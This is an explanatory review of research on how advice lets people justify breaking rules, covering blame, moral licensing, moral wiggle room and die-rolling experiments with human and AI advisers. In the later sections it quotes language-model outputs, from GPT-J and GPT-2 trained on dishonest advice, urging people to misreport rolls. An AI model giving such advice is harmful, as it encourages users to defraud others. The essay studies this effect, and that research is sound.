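# How people use advice to justify breaking rules, and how blame is shared with AI systems

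## What is being asked and how it is measured

Advice can make it easier to break a rule. A person who would hesitate to lie for money alone may do so once someone else suggests it, and may later point to the adviser. Psychologists and behavioural economists study when this happens, with human advisers and now also with chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Philosophers and lawyers ask when having taken advice should lessen a person's blame. One related subject is moral licensing, in which a past good deed increases tolerance for a later bad one. Another is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels or bears less responsibility because others could also have acted. A third is delegation, in which a person hands the act itself to another agent, whereas someone who takes advice still has to act.

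Suppose an employee has dinner with an old friend, pays £60, and wonders whether to claim it as a business expense. Company policy covers only meals with clients. The employee asks an adviser, either a colleague or a chatbot, and is told to claim it. The employee does, and the company pays.

Three questions arise. Did the advice make the employee more likely to make the claim? Does the employee feel less responsible for it because the suggestion came from elsewhere? And do others, such as the finance department, blame or punish the employee less?

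Advice can affect whether a person breaks a rule, how responsible they feel, and how harshly others judge them. These effects can differ, though they are easy to confuse if we assume that advice works by taking responsibility off the person who follows it. Suppose an employee submits a false claim after asking for advice. They may have decided to submit it before asking anyone, so the advice changed only how they felt about it. Or the advice may have tipped the decision by suggesting that everybody in the office does this, while the employee felt just as responsible. The finance department can't see which of these happened. It may care only that the claim was false, or it may be harsher than usual because it assumes that someone who stopped to ask must have had doubts.

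### Responsibility, blame, punishment and liability

"Responsible" has at least two meanings. People are causally responsible for an outcome if they helped bring it about, and morally responsible if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Moral responsibility requires capacities that normal adults have and that most people think young children and animals lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it. An employee who had honestly misread the expenses policy would be in much the same position. If the employee would otherwise have paid for the dinner, the adviser is also a cause of the company's loss, whether that adviser is a colleague or a chatbot. It is much harder to say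 whether a chatbot can also be morally responsible.

Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) treat it as both a mental and a social act that needs justification. They distinguish it from anger and from the judgment that an act was wrong. So a finance manager could think the claim was wrong but not blame the employee much, perhaps because the policy is badly written. The manager could also be angry but, on reflection, have no good grounds for blame.

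Punishment is a burden that someone imposes for a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), legal punishment is meant both to burden the offender and to condemn the offence, while a penalty such as a parking ticket need not do both. The workplace counterpart would be a formal reprimand with a lost bonus. Having to give back the £60 would not count, since it only restores the company's earlier position. A punishment fails if it leaves the wrongdoer no worse off than before the wrong. The usual civil remedies can still succeed in that case because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains, they exist to wipe out the victim's loss.

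Liability is a legal duty to pay or answer for something, and it can exist without blame. The employee who misread the policy may still owe the company £60, and criminal law includes some strict liability offences, which a person can commit without being at fault.

These distinctions affect how to read the evidence, because people weigh different facts in each judgment. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that judgments of wrongness depend mostly on what a person intended and believed, while blame and punishment also depend on how much harm followed. If the employee's false claim happened to set off a tax inspection that cost the company thousands, the employee's state of mind would be the same. Observers might rate the claim no more wrong but want a heavier punishment. Two studies of advice could therefore disagree only because one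 measured wrongness and the other measured punishment.

### Justifications and excuses

When challenged, the employee can admit the claim and still offer a justification or an excuse. The legal philosopher John Gardner opens *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law* with answers people might give to the question "Why did you hit him?" One is that the other man was trying to strangle the speaker. This is a justification, because the speaker is claiming that hitting him was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Another is that the speaker lost his temper after an afternoon of provocation. This is an excuse, because the speaker is asking for understanding without claiming that hitting him was right.

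In the expense case, "my friend is thinking of becoming a client, so the company ought to pay" is an attempted justification, while "I shouldn't have claimed it, but I had been here a week and my manager told me to" is an excuse. Advice can be part of either. "I was told I could" may show that the claim was in order if the adviser had the authority to approve the meal, but it can at most excuse the claim if the adviser was mistaken. A chatbot ordinarily has no authority to approve anything, which suggests that "the chatbot told me" is usually an excuse at most.

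On the familiar account, a justification denies wrongdoing and an excuse denies responsibility or culpability. Gardner and others have objected to both parts of this account. Someone who harms an innocent bystander to prevent a much greater harm may be justified and still have wronged the bystander. Someone whose excuse is that they committed a crime under threat of death was thinking clearly, and so does not deny responsibility. For the employee, a simpler distinction can work. A justification claims that the act was acceptable, while an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies full blame.

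Psychologists use "justification" more loosely. A self-serving justification is a reason that lets a person break a rule for gain and still feel honest. The reason need not be good, and the person need not tell it to anyone. The employee who thinks "it did say I could claim it" has a self-serving justification, even if a court or finance department would reject it.

### Measuring dishonesty with a die

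Researchers can seldom watch real employees decide whether to submit false claims, so the standard substitute is a die-rolling task from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns money based on that report. In the original version, a report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged participants to roll several times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, although only the first roll counted. This made it obvious that nobody could catch a liar.

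In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave the task to people who had just read advice from a person or an AI system. In their version, pay rose by 50p with each number reported, up to £3 for a six, and a randomly chosen tenth of participants received this money.

Researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the reports with what a fair die would produce. If everyone is honest, the expected average is 3.5 and the expected share of sixes is one in six, or 16.7%. If a fraction *q* of people always report a six and everyone else is honest, the expected average becomes 3.5 + 2.5*q* and the expected share of sixes becomes 1/6 + 5*q*/6. With *q* at one fifth, the average is 4.0 and 33% of reports are sixes. The average is also 4.0 if 60% of people add one to whatever they rolled and leave sixes alone, but then only 27% of reports are sixes.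 It therefore helps to check the share of sixes as well, because the average alone does not distinguish a few people telling large lies from many telling small ones.

Small differences between groups may be due to chance. Each group in the advice experiment had about 200 people, and if everyone in a group that size is honest, the average will usually fall between 3.3 and 3.7.

The task suits the first of the three questions well. If the experimenter randomly assigns people to read advice or no advice, a difference between the groups' reports shows the effect of the advice. This comparison matters more here than the distance from 3.5, which also includes any lying that would have happened without the advice.

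The task cannot show which participants lied or what they were thinking. Like the expense claim, it involves a private fact and a self-serving report at an organisation's expense, but participants have no job to lose and at most a few pounds to gain. Leib and colleagues defend the task's realism by citing studies in which people who reported higher rolls were also more likely to dodge fares or miss work without a reason. Those studies offer some reassurance, but they do not show whether advice works the same way outside the laboratory.

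The second question is how responsible the advised person feels, which researchers mostly have to measure by asking. After the die roll, Leib and colleagues had participants rate their guilt, how justifiable it is to over-report, and how responsibility for the report was divided between themselves and the adviser. Both honest participants and liars answered, and researchers can't tell them apart because the task depends on the rolls being private. An average rating of responsibility for "the reported outcome" therefore combines answers from people who lied and people who didn't.

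### Measuring blame and punishment

In costly punishment, observers can give up some of their own money to reduce someone else's, which shows whether they will act on their disapproval. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) gave each observer 70 points, worth 4p each, and let them spend up to 20 on punishing a person who had made a choice with or without advice. Each point spent took three from that person. If the person had earned 100 points and the observer spent 10, the person finished with 70 (£2.80) and the observer with 60 (£2.40). Each observer made ten such decisions, about different combinations of advice and behaviour. The experimenters then picked a tenth of the observers at random and carried out one decision from each, so any decision could have affected what people were paid.

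An advantage of this measure is that observers must pay to punish, so someone who merely wants to appear principled can't do so for free, as they could by giving a harsh rating. But low spending is hard to interpret, because an observer may blame the person a great deal and still prefer to keep the points. The measure also leaves out most forms of punishment in an office, such as gossip, a bad reference or dismissal. In this design, observers could take points only from the person who received the advice, not from the adviser. It can therefore show whether advice protects the person who followed it, but not how observers would have divided punishment if they could also have punished the adviser.

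Much of the remaining evidence comes from imagined scenarios, in which participants read a short story and rate the people or systems in it. This method is inexpensive, and it lets researchers change a single detail, such as "colleague" to "chatbot", while keeping the rest of the story fixed. Researchers can also use it to study harms that nobody could ethically cause. For example, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*.

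One drawback of these stories is that nothing is at stake for the person answering. Another is that they are too clear. Carro and Lagnado deliberately spelled out what each party contributed, which is sensible in an experiment, but a real finance department would have to guess what the employee asked, what answer came back and whether the employee believed it. Kupfer and colleagues warn that real wrongdoing is often ambiguous in this way, and that people may take even less account of intentions outside the laboratory than they do in experiments.

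The wording of the rating also matters. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, Lima and colleagues asked separately about causality, blame, liability and answerability, among other notions. When researchers ask only "how responsible was the AI?", each participant has to choose one of these meanings, and the researchers don't know which.

### One scale or two

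Researchers commonly use two methods to measure how people assign responsibility to an adviser and the person advised. One is separate ratings, where each party gets its own score, for example from 0 to 100. Carro and Lagnado did this for causality, blame and foreseeability, and their instructions did not require the scores to add up to a fixed total. The other is a split responsibility scale, a single line with one party at each end. In both experiments by Leib and colleagues, 0 meant that the person advised was fully responsible, 100 that the adviser was, and 50 that they shared responsibility equally. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, used sliders of this kind to ask which of two members of an imagined bank lending team was responsible and which should take most of the punishment. Higher scores in their study mean more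 responsibility for the participant or the human in the story, the reverse of the direction Leib and colleagues used.

On a split scale, any blame added to one party is taken from the other. Someone who thinks the employee and the adviser are both thoroughly to blame will mark 50, as will someone who thinks neither did much wrong. Comparisons between kinds of adviser can be even more misleading. Suppose observers hold the employee just as responsible whoever gave the advice, but hold a chatbot less responsible than a colleague. The figures here are invented, and the last column assumes that people divide the line in proportion to how responsible they think each party is.

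| Adviser | Employee, separate rating | Adviser, separate rating | Employee's share on a split scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 80 | 60 | 57 |
| Chatbot | 80 | 20 | 80 |

On the split scale, the employee's responsibility appears to rise by 23 points when the adviser is a chatbot. This is entirely because people hold the adviser less responsible, while their judgment of the employee stays the same.

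The split scale is right for some purposes, such as a court dividing a fixed bill between two parties, where more for one means less for the other. Separate ratings are better evidence of whether advice reduces the blame that falls on the employee, and they extend easily to further parties such as the company that built the chatbot. They are not perfectly independent, though, since a participant who rates two parties one after the other may well compare them.

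## Moral licensing: when a good deed makes a later wrong easier

Suppose the employee with the £60 dinner asks nobody for advice, but spent the weekend helping at a charity event. On Monday they claim for the dinner with less hesitation than they would otherwise have felt. This effect, in which a good deed makes a later wrong easier, is called moral licensing. The research on it is too narrow to show that advice licenses a false claim in the same way.

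In a typical experiment, one group does something good, or recalls or imagines doing it, while a control group does something neutral. Both groups then face the same temptation. Licensing has occurred if the first group behaves worse. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) counts an effect as moral licensing only if it follows a good deed, or at least the memory or intention of one. The review left out an experiment in which people only looked at organic products, because looking is not a deed.

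The choice of control group also matters. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, describe an experiment in which people who had recalled a moral act cheated more on a maths task than people who had recalled an immoral one. This may be licensing, or it may be what psychologists call moral cleansing, where people who have just remembered doing wrong behave unusually well to make up for it. Without a neutral group, we can't tell which happened.

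### Credits and credentials

Merritt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a good deed might license a bad one. In the first, a person earns moral credits from good deeds and can later spend them on bad ones, like money in a bank account. For example, an employee who worked over the weekend might claim a private dinner as a business expense, knowing that the claim is wrong but feeling that the extra work has earned it.

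In the second, a good record serves as moral credentials, which change how the later act looks. Suppose the friend might one day become a client, so it is unclear whether the dinner was business. An employee who has always been scrupulous may think, "I don't fiddle my expenses, so this must be a fair claim." This resembles a justification, since the claim now seems acceptable. Credits are closer to an excuse, though an odd one, because a weekend of charity work does not explain why the employee made a false claim.

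The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the employee is spending credits, they should think the claim is as wrong as anyone else would, feel somewhat worse after making it, and eventually run out of credits. If they are relying on credentials, the claim should seem less wrong to them, and they could keep making similar claims as long as each one could be interpreted charitably. Credentials should also work best when the good and bad deeds are of the same kind. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment by Mazar and Zhong in which people who had shopped from a mostly "green" range of products were later more likely to cheat for money and to take more than they had won. Credits explain this result more naturally, because buying an efficient light bulb does not make taking someone's money seem less like theft.

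Observers can grant a licence too. In *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* (Ran, Hou and colleagues, 2022), 355 students in Beijing read about Li, who hacked into other players' game accounts and gave some of them to friends. Half the students had first read that Li had raised nearly 800,000 yuan online for earthquake victims. On a scale from 1 to 7, condemnation averaged 5.85 without the good deed and 4.75 with it. Because 4.75 is still above the midpoint, Ran and colleagues infer that students saw the hacking as wrong but partly offset by the good deed, as the credits account predicts. I would expect a similar figure if the good deed had made the hacking itself look somewhat less bad. The scale averages ratings of Li's morality, blame, deserved punishment and how excusable the hacking was, so it does not separate the two accounts well.

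An experiment by Effron and Monin, summarised by Merritt and colleagues, better separates the two ways a good record can make people lenient. Participants read about an executive who had done something suspect, such as promoting five white employees over two black ones. If his motive was unclear, a good record on minority recruitment made them more lenient by changing how they interpreted the decision. A good record in an unrelated area also made them more lenient, but without changing their interpretation. When he had plainly discriminated, a history of campaigning for minority recruitment didn't make them more lenient, because it made him look like a hypocrite. A finance department might react in the same way to a false expense claim from the person who wrote the expenses policy.

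### The first experiments

Research under the name moral licensing began with Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In its first experiment, one group of Princeton students judged five sexist statements about "most women", such as that they "are not really smart". A second group judged statements about "some women", which are harder to reject outright, and a third group read none. All the students then imagined managing a cement company and rated whether a sales job there was better suited to a man or a woman, where 4 meant neither and higher numbers favoured a man. Men who had read the "most" statements, and so had rejected more of them, averaged 5.1, while the other two groups of men averaged 4.4 and 4.6. Women's answers did not differ between the groups.

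In the second experiment, 132 students first chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white woman, a black man or, in the control group, a white man. Students who had been able to choose the woman or the black man then leaned further towards a man or a white person for a different job than the control group did, averaging 4.8 against 4.4. Monin and Miller point out that rejecting the best applicant would have been self-defeating, so choosing that person was hardly evidence of an open mind. Even this very small good deed seems to have been enough to license the later preference.

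Monin and Miller then tested whether the licence depends on other people knowing about the good deed. If it works through reputation, it should fail when the person who sees the second answer doesn't know about the first, but it should survive if it works through self-image. They had some students give the second answer to a new experimenter, who brought what seemed to be an unrelated questionnaire. These students averaged 4.8, compared with 4.9 for those who dealt with one experimenter throughout and 4.2 for the control group. This suggests that self-image plays some part, but the evidence is weak because the three groups had only 30 students in total.

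These students expressed a preference that might look prejudiced, in a scenario that also gave them a respectable reason for it. They broke no rule, and what they did is quite different from filing a false expense claim.

### Replications and the role of an audience

Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons, with 7,397 participants, and estimated that the licensed and control groups differed by 0.31 standard deviations on average (*d* = 0.31). If scores follow a bell curve, the average licensed person behaved worse than about 62% of the control group.

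This figure may be too high. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, and the average comparison involved only about 80 people, while an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size requires about 330. If small studies are mostly published when they happen to find an effect, their average will overstate it. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kuper and Bott tried two corrections for this bias in 2019 and got estimates of −0.05 and 0.18. Another meta-analysis, by Ferguson and colleagues in 2024, put the effect at 0.11.

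Direct replication has produced even weaker support. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans in *Licensing via Credentials*, after reviewers had approved the plan. In the version about ethnicity, the effect was close to zero. In the version about gender, people who could first choose a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards, the reverse of the original effect (*d* between −0.50 and −0.38). Chambers (2024) calls the study "a resounding non-replication" in the editor's verdict, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, wondered whether the meaning of the first choice had changed. Students twenty years earlier may have felt they were choosing an applicant despite her sex, whereas participants now may feel they are choosing her because of it.

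Rotella and colleagues suggest instead that the failures occurred because licensing needs an audience, which online experiments rarely have. They classified 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, by whether anyone could see what participants did. Someone alone at a computer counted as unobserved, someone in a shared laboratory as partly observed, and someone who answered directly to an experimenter as observed. They measured effect size with *g*, a version of *d* adjusted for small samples.

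| Observation | Effects | Participants | *g* before correcting for publication bias | *g* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

These results favour the explanation based on reputation, in which people who have shown others that they are good can behave a little worse in front of them without much harm to their reputation. Self-image alone would not explain why an audience makes a difference. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on self-image inconclusive, because the unobserved experiments were not designed to test it.

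I put limited weight on the figure of 0.51 because it comes from 11 effects with about 50 people each, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The original researchers also did not randomly assign people to be watched or left alone across these studies, so the observed experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. A simple reputation account also does not explain why Monin and Miller's students acted just as freely in front of someone who knew nothing of their good deed. That may have been chance, but Merritt and colleagues suggest that people in private might imagine how others would react if they knew everything.

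This suggests that a weekend of charity work is more likely to make the employee less strict about following the rules if the manager who reads the claim also saw them volunteering.

### When a good deed makes people behave better

The absence of an audience might explain why Xiao and colleagues found nothing for ethnicity, but not why their gender result was reversed. Theories of moral consistency predict a reversal. On these theories, people who see themselves doing good conclude that they are good, and then try to live up to it. In the best-known example, the foot-in-the-door effect, people who had answered a short telephone survey were later more willing to let five men inspect their home for two hours. By this reasoning, a weekend of charity work should make the employee less likely to submit a false claim.

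Monin and Miller try to reconcile the two effects by asking which act changes how people interpret the other. Someone who helps when it is easy but refuses when it is hard looks like a fair-weather friend, so the refusal would make the earlier help look less good. But if the second act is ambiguous, the first can make it look innocent. Licensing should therefore be stronger for ambiguous acts than for clear wrongs. Rotella and colleagues tested this by having coders rate how ambiguous each act was, and found no reliable difference. The coders may not have seen the acts as participants did, but for now this explanation lacks support.

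Another proposal is that licensing depends on what people think their good deed shows about them. A review co-written by the psychologist Daniel Effron concludes that licensing is most likely when people think their good behaviour proves they are not immoral, but don't see morality as central to who they are. An employee who thinks "I'm no thief" might then feel free to make the claim, while one who thinks "I'm an honest person" would not. Merritt and colleagues describe some evidence for such a difference. After endorsing Barack Obama, people who scored higher on a measure of prejudice gave more of a pot of money to an organisation serving a white community. Those who scored lower tended to give more to one serving a black community, though this result was marginal.

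These ideas are plausible, but they make it easy to explain any result after the fact, because researchers can attribute worse behavior to licensing and better behavior to consistency. To test the ideas usefully, researchers have to predict before the study which people will behave worse and which will behave better.

### A cheap excuse

In the studies described so far, people had at least done, recalled or imagined something good. *A little good is good enough* (Engel and Szech, 2020) studied a weaker case, in which the good feature belongs to a product. Participants in Germany chose between a towel from a factory with certified working conditions and a towel from a factory without that certification, which came with a sum of money between €0.25 and €12. Varying the sum showed how much each person would give up for the workers' sake. Both towels were organic cotton for half the participants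 and conventional cotton for the other half. The instructions explained that growing cotton and sewing towels are separate steps, often in different countries, so organic cotton doesn't benefit the people who sew.

Participants with conventional towels gave up €5.73 on average for the certified factory, while those with organic towels gave up only €4.00. About half an hour later, Engel and Szech asked everyone whether they would share their €2 attendance fee with refugees at a local camp. Of the 50 people in each group, 72% agreed in the conventional group and 56% in the organic group. This second result is weaker, because it just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.048) and would miss it on a two-sided one.

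To test whether people simply care less about a second good feature once a product has one, Engel and Szech ran the experiment again 19 months later and made it obvious that a coin toss decided who got organic cotton. The effect disappeared, even though the towels were just as organic as before. People in the organic group now gave up €5.49 and those in the conventional group €4.86, a difference that could easily be chance. Engel and Szech conclude that the excuse works only if people can take some credit for the good feature. This is a little strange, because the original experiment also assigned the cotton at random, though without drawing attention to it.

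Engel and Szech also paid outsiders to guess what participants in the original experiment would do. The outsiders' average guesses were almost the same for the two groups, €4.39 for organic and €4.33 for conventional. If people generally fail to foresee this effect, a manager who reads the employee's claim may not think to look for it.

Engel and Szech call the towel choice "static" licensing because the good feature and the neglect of the workers belong to the same decision. By the strict definition, it is not moral licensing, since no good deed came first. It is closer to how people use advice, because in both cases they make use of a reason that their circumstances provide.

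### Is following advice moral licensing?

Following the advice in the original expense case is not moral licensing by Blanken and colleagues' standard, because the employee does no good deed before making the claim. The advice is a self-serving justification, or it lets the employee treat the adviser as the real author of the claim. Either could happen even if the employee had behaved terribly in the past.

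Advice can also be called licensing in a looser sense. Blanken and colleagues mention a broader category, psychological licensing, which covers anything in a person's history, social context or group membership that seems to permit an otherwise discrediting act. "My colleague told me to" could count as social context. I see no harm in using the word this way, as long as nobody then applies the evidence on good deeds to advice. Advice might still lead people to make false claims even if moral licensing turned out not to exist.

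Advice-taking could become moral licensing in the strict sense if asking felt virtuous. The employee might see checking as conscientious, and then feel freer to claim regardless of the answer. An employee who has already decided to claim might even ask a chatbot for this reason. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to turn down a black job candidate first tried to establish that they were not racist. Those experiments were not about advice, though, and people may not regard asking for it as a good deed.

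*Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion* (Khalil and Feltovich, 2018) instead defines licensing by motive, as the insincere use of a good act to cover up a bad one, whichever comes first. On this view, an employee who consults a chatbot only to have an excuse is licensing, even if they ask after submitting the claim. Asking in good faith and getting a bad answer doesn't count. This definition captures something the usual one misses, but it makes licensing hard to study because researchers can't see sincerity directly. Sincerity may matter more for how others react. In Khalil and Feltovich's experiment, people punished those whose apologies they suspected were insincere, and a finance manager might react the same way to a question asked for show.

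In some licensing experiments that involve advice, the adviser is the person with the licence. In work by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers who stood to gain from misleading someone either disclosed this conflict of interest or did not. Disclosure is the good deed, and worse advice afterwards would be the licensed wrong. Results are mixed across the four comparisons that Blanken and colleagues list. Two show sizeable licensing effects (0.58 and 0.40), one shows almost none (0.04), and the largest comparison, with 348 people, shows a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.15).

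An experimenter could test moral licensing in people who take advice by randomly assigning some participants to ask for advice before a die roll and varying the answer they get. If asking is itself a licence, those who asked should over-report more than those who didn't, even when the answer is a neutral "that's up to you". They might also behave worse in an unrelated task. If advice works as a justification, over-reporting should depend on whether the advice encourages lying. The die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues comes closer to testing justification, because participants were given advice to read and so had little reason to feel virtuous for having asked.

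## Advice as a justification for breaking a rule

Many people want the money they could get by cheating but also want to keep feeling honest. One theory is that they therefore cheat only as far as they can justify it to themselves. *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), a review of how people and machines encourage wrongdoing, cites meta-analyses of people facing temptation alone that support this theory.

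The theory would explain why people who know they can't be caught still claim less money than they could. In the die-rolling task, someone who cared only about money would always report a six. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants who got no advice reported 3.99 on average, much nearer to the honest average of 3.5 than to 6. This average doesn't prove much on its own, since a few people lying as much as they could might also produce it. But the theory also predicts that people will lie more once they have a justification, even if the money and the risk stay the same.

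### Rolls that don't count

Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) tested this prediction in *Justified ethicality*. Some participants rolled three times, with only the first roll counting, as in the original task. Others saw only one roll. Nobody could catch a liar in either group, but those who saw only one roll lied less.

Suppose a participant rolls a two, then a five, then a three. Reporting the five is a lie, because only the first roll counts. But the five did come up, and it could easily have come first. The chance that none of three rolls is a six is (5/6)³, or 58%, so someone who always reports the best of three will report a six 42% of the time. Their average report will be 4.96, compared with an honest average of 3.5.

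Shalvi and colleagues also found that seeing better rolls made lies seem less unethical, so the extra rolls work like a justification rather than an excuse. Bassarak and colleagues (2017) point out that participants both produced the extra rolls and saw them, which makes it unclear which of the two supplies the justification. This matters for advice, which a person reads but does not produce.

A reason can also be imaginary. Effron and colleagues (2024) explain that imagined alternatives to what happened suit people who want a particular conclusion, because such alternatives are easier to come by than facts, may be more numerous, and cannot be checked. For example, the employee can always think that the friend would have become a client if the evening had gone a little differently.

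### Moral wiggle room

People can also avoid feeling dishonest or selfish by not finding something out. Kuang, Dana and Weber studied this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) using a simple form of the dictator game. One person chooses between two ways of splitting money with someone else. Suppose option A pays the chooser $6 and the other person $1, while option B pays each $5. Someone who picks B seems to care about fairness.

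Now suppose the chooser sees only their own payment. Option A might leave the other person with $1 or $5, and the chooser can click a button to find out which for free. Anyone who wants to be fair should click, but participants given this choice often stayed ignorant, and they behaved less generously as a result. Some of the apparent generosity in the ordinary game may therefore come from people who would rather act selfishly if they could avoid knowing how their choice affects the other person.

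Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed this result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with a double-blind design, which in such games normally means that even the experimenter can't tell who chose what. Participants would then have had little reason to stay ignorant to impress the experimenter, so they were more likely protecting their own opinion of themselves.

Moral wiggle room is uncertainty that lets people act selfishly without seeing themselves as selfish. The employee could create this uncertainty by never opening the expenses policy. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical paper on these experiments, classifies the button result as strategic ignorance. It adds that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when their peers share it. An adviser who says "of course you can claim that" could serve as such a peer.

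Advice is harder to use as a justification for misreporting a die roll, because the participant knows what they rolled and that any other report is false. The advice can only make it less clear whether the lie is acceptable. The employee can use advice more easily, because they may also be unsure whether the friend counts as a client.

### An experiment with human and AI advice

Leib and colleagues tested whether advice could supply the missing reason, and whether it mattered if the advice came from a person or an AI system. They first asked 367 people to write advice about the die-rolling task. One group could earn a £3 bonus if their reader reported the true roll, and another could earn it if their reader reported a six. The writers were not allowed to mention the bonus or use any numbers.

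The researchers then trained a language model, GPT-J, on these texts, separately for honest and dishonest advice. GPT-J, released by the research group EleutherAI in 2021, has six billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. It continues a text by predicting the next word. The researchers used it to write short passages in advance, so participants could not ask it anything.

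Two coders unaware of the experimental conditions checked samples of the texts for coherence and clear advice. About 79% of the AI texts passed, compared with 57% of the human texts that encouraged honesty and 65% of those that encouraged lying. After a further check on grammar, Leib and colleagues randomly picked 20 texts of each kind, 80 in total. They therefore compared only texts that had passed these checks, so the result is weak evidence about the unscreened output of either source.

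Much of the dishonest advice included reasons. One text that Leib and colleagues generated with GPT-J includes the words "there's no harm in being a little bit dishonest". One person wrote "there is a time to be honest and this is not it".

Leib and colleagues randomly assigned 1,817 other people to nine groups. One group got no advice. The other eight got advice, with one group for each combination of source (human or AI), message (lie or be honest) and disclosure (source revealed or not). When the researchers disclosed the source, they also explained how they had collected or generated the text. Otherwise, they told participants that a human and an AI were equally likely to have written it.

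| Advice | Average report, source not disclosed | Average report, source disclosed | Share of sixes, source not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | – | 20.7% |
| AI, to lie | 4.60 | 4.62 | 32.4% |
| Human, to lie | 4.59 | 4.59 | 38.9% |
| AI, to be honest | 4.01 | 4.07 | 21.9% |
| Human, to be honest | 3.93 | 3.88 | 19.3% |

Three of the averages for disclosed sources are sums of coefficients from the published regression. The preprint lists the first three averages for undisclosed sources as 3.98, 4.59 and 4.58, which are the same figures truncated instead of rounded.

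Advice to lie raised the average reported die roll by about 0.6, whether a person or an AI wrote it. For AI advice, the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. An extra 0.6 on the die was worth only 30p at most.

Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, even though some of it included threats. One AI text contained the warning that "the computer can see everything", and a human writer claimed that a false report would earn nothing. Both claims were false, and participants who understood the instructions had little reason to believe them. The theory can explain why only advice to lie worked, because people who are tempted to lie can use a reason to do it but have no use for a reason against it. A simpler explanation is that everybody already knew they were supposed to be honest, so they learned nothing new from the advice.

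The writers of dishonest advice earned their bonus only for a six, which may have made their advice unusually blunt. Leib and colleagues therefore ran four more groups, with 793 people, using advice from writers who would earn the same amount as their reader. Only 80% of the human texts and 55% of the AI texts in these groups encouraged lying, but average reports still ranged from 4.25 to 4.57. Three groups had clearly higher averages than the group without advice. The lowest group, which read AI advice without being told its source, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.066).

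### How many people lied

The share of sixes gives a rough idea of how many people the advice affected, if we assume that everyone who rolls a six reports it and that people lie only by reporting a six. Of 600 people, about 100 will roll a six and 500 will not. Without advice, 20.65% of reports were sixes, or about 124 people, so 24 of the 500 must have lied, or about 5%. After AI advice to lie, 32.44% of reports were sixes, or about 195 people, so 95 of the 500 must have lied, or about 19%.

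If *s* is the share of people who reported a six, the share of people with lower rolls who lied by reporting a six is (6*s* − 1)/5. The real groups had only about 200 people, so these estimates are imprecise. The 5% could be anywhere from zero to about 11%, and the 19% from about 12% to 26%.

The averages show that people did not lie only by reporting sixes. If they had, the average report would have been 3.62 without advice and 3.97 after AI advice to lie. The actual averages were 3.99 and 4.60, so other people must have told smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a five, which the 19% leaves out.

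We would expect such partial lies if people lie only as far as they can justify. But some people may have avoided reporting sixes because they look suspicious, even when nobody can prove anything. The advice may also have contributed, since one GPT-J text suggested a smaller lie: "Add a few points to it and you're good to go."

People reported more sixes after human advice than after AI advice, and the same formula gives 27% for human advice. But the average reports were almost identical for the two kinds of advice, and the difference in sixes could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.173).

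The claim that people are "15% more likely to lie because of AI", made in a press release from the public relations firm BlueSky Education, is misleading. The 15% is the rise in the average reported die roll, from 3.99 to 4.60. Honest reports would average 3.5. The excess above that more than doubled, from 0.49 to 1.10, and the estimated share of people who falsely reported a six roughly quadrupled.

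### Has anyone repeated it?

In *Replication Report*, Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025) reran the analysis on the original data and confirmed the main results, which also held when they changed the statistical methods. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show that new participants would behave the same way.

An earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), gives some evidence on this. The team recruited 1,572 people for a die-rolling task in pairs. The first person rolled in private and reported a number, and the second person saw that report before rolling and reporting their own. Both earned money only if the two reports matched, and higher matches paid more. The first person read advice, some of it from GPT-2, an older model than GPT-J.

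First movers reported 4.22 on average without advice, 4.22 after AI advice to be honest and 4.99 after AI advice to lie. Disclosing the source again made no difference. Reports were higher than in the other experiment, both with and without advice, perhaps because helping the other person gave first movers another reason to lie. But the two experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't test this explanation.

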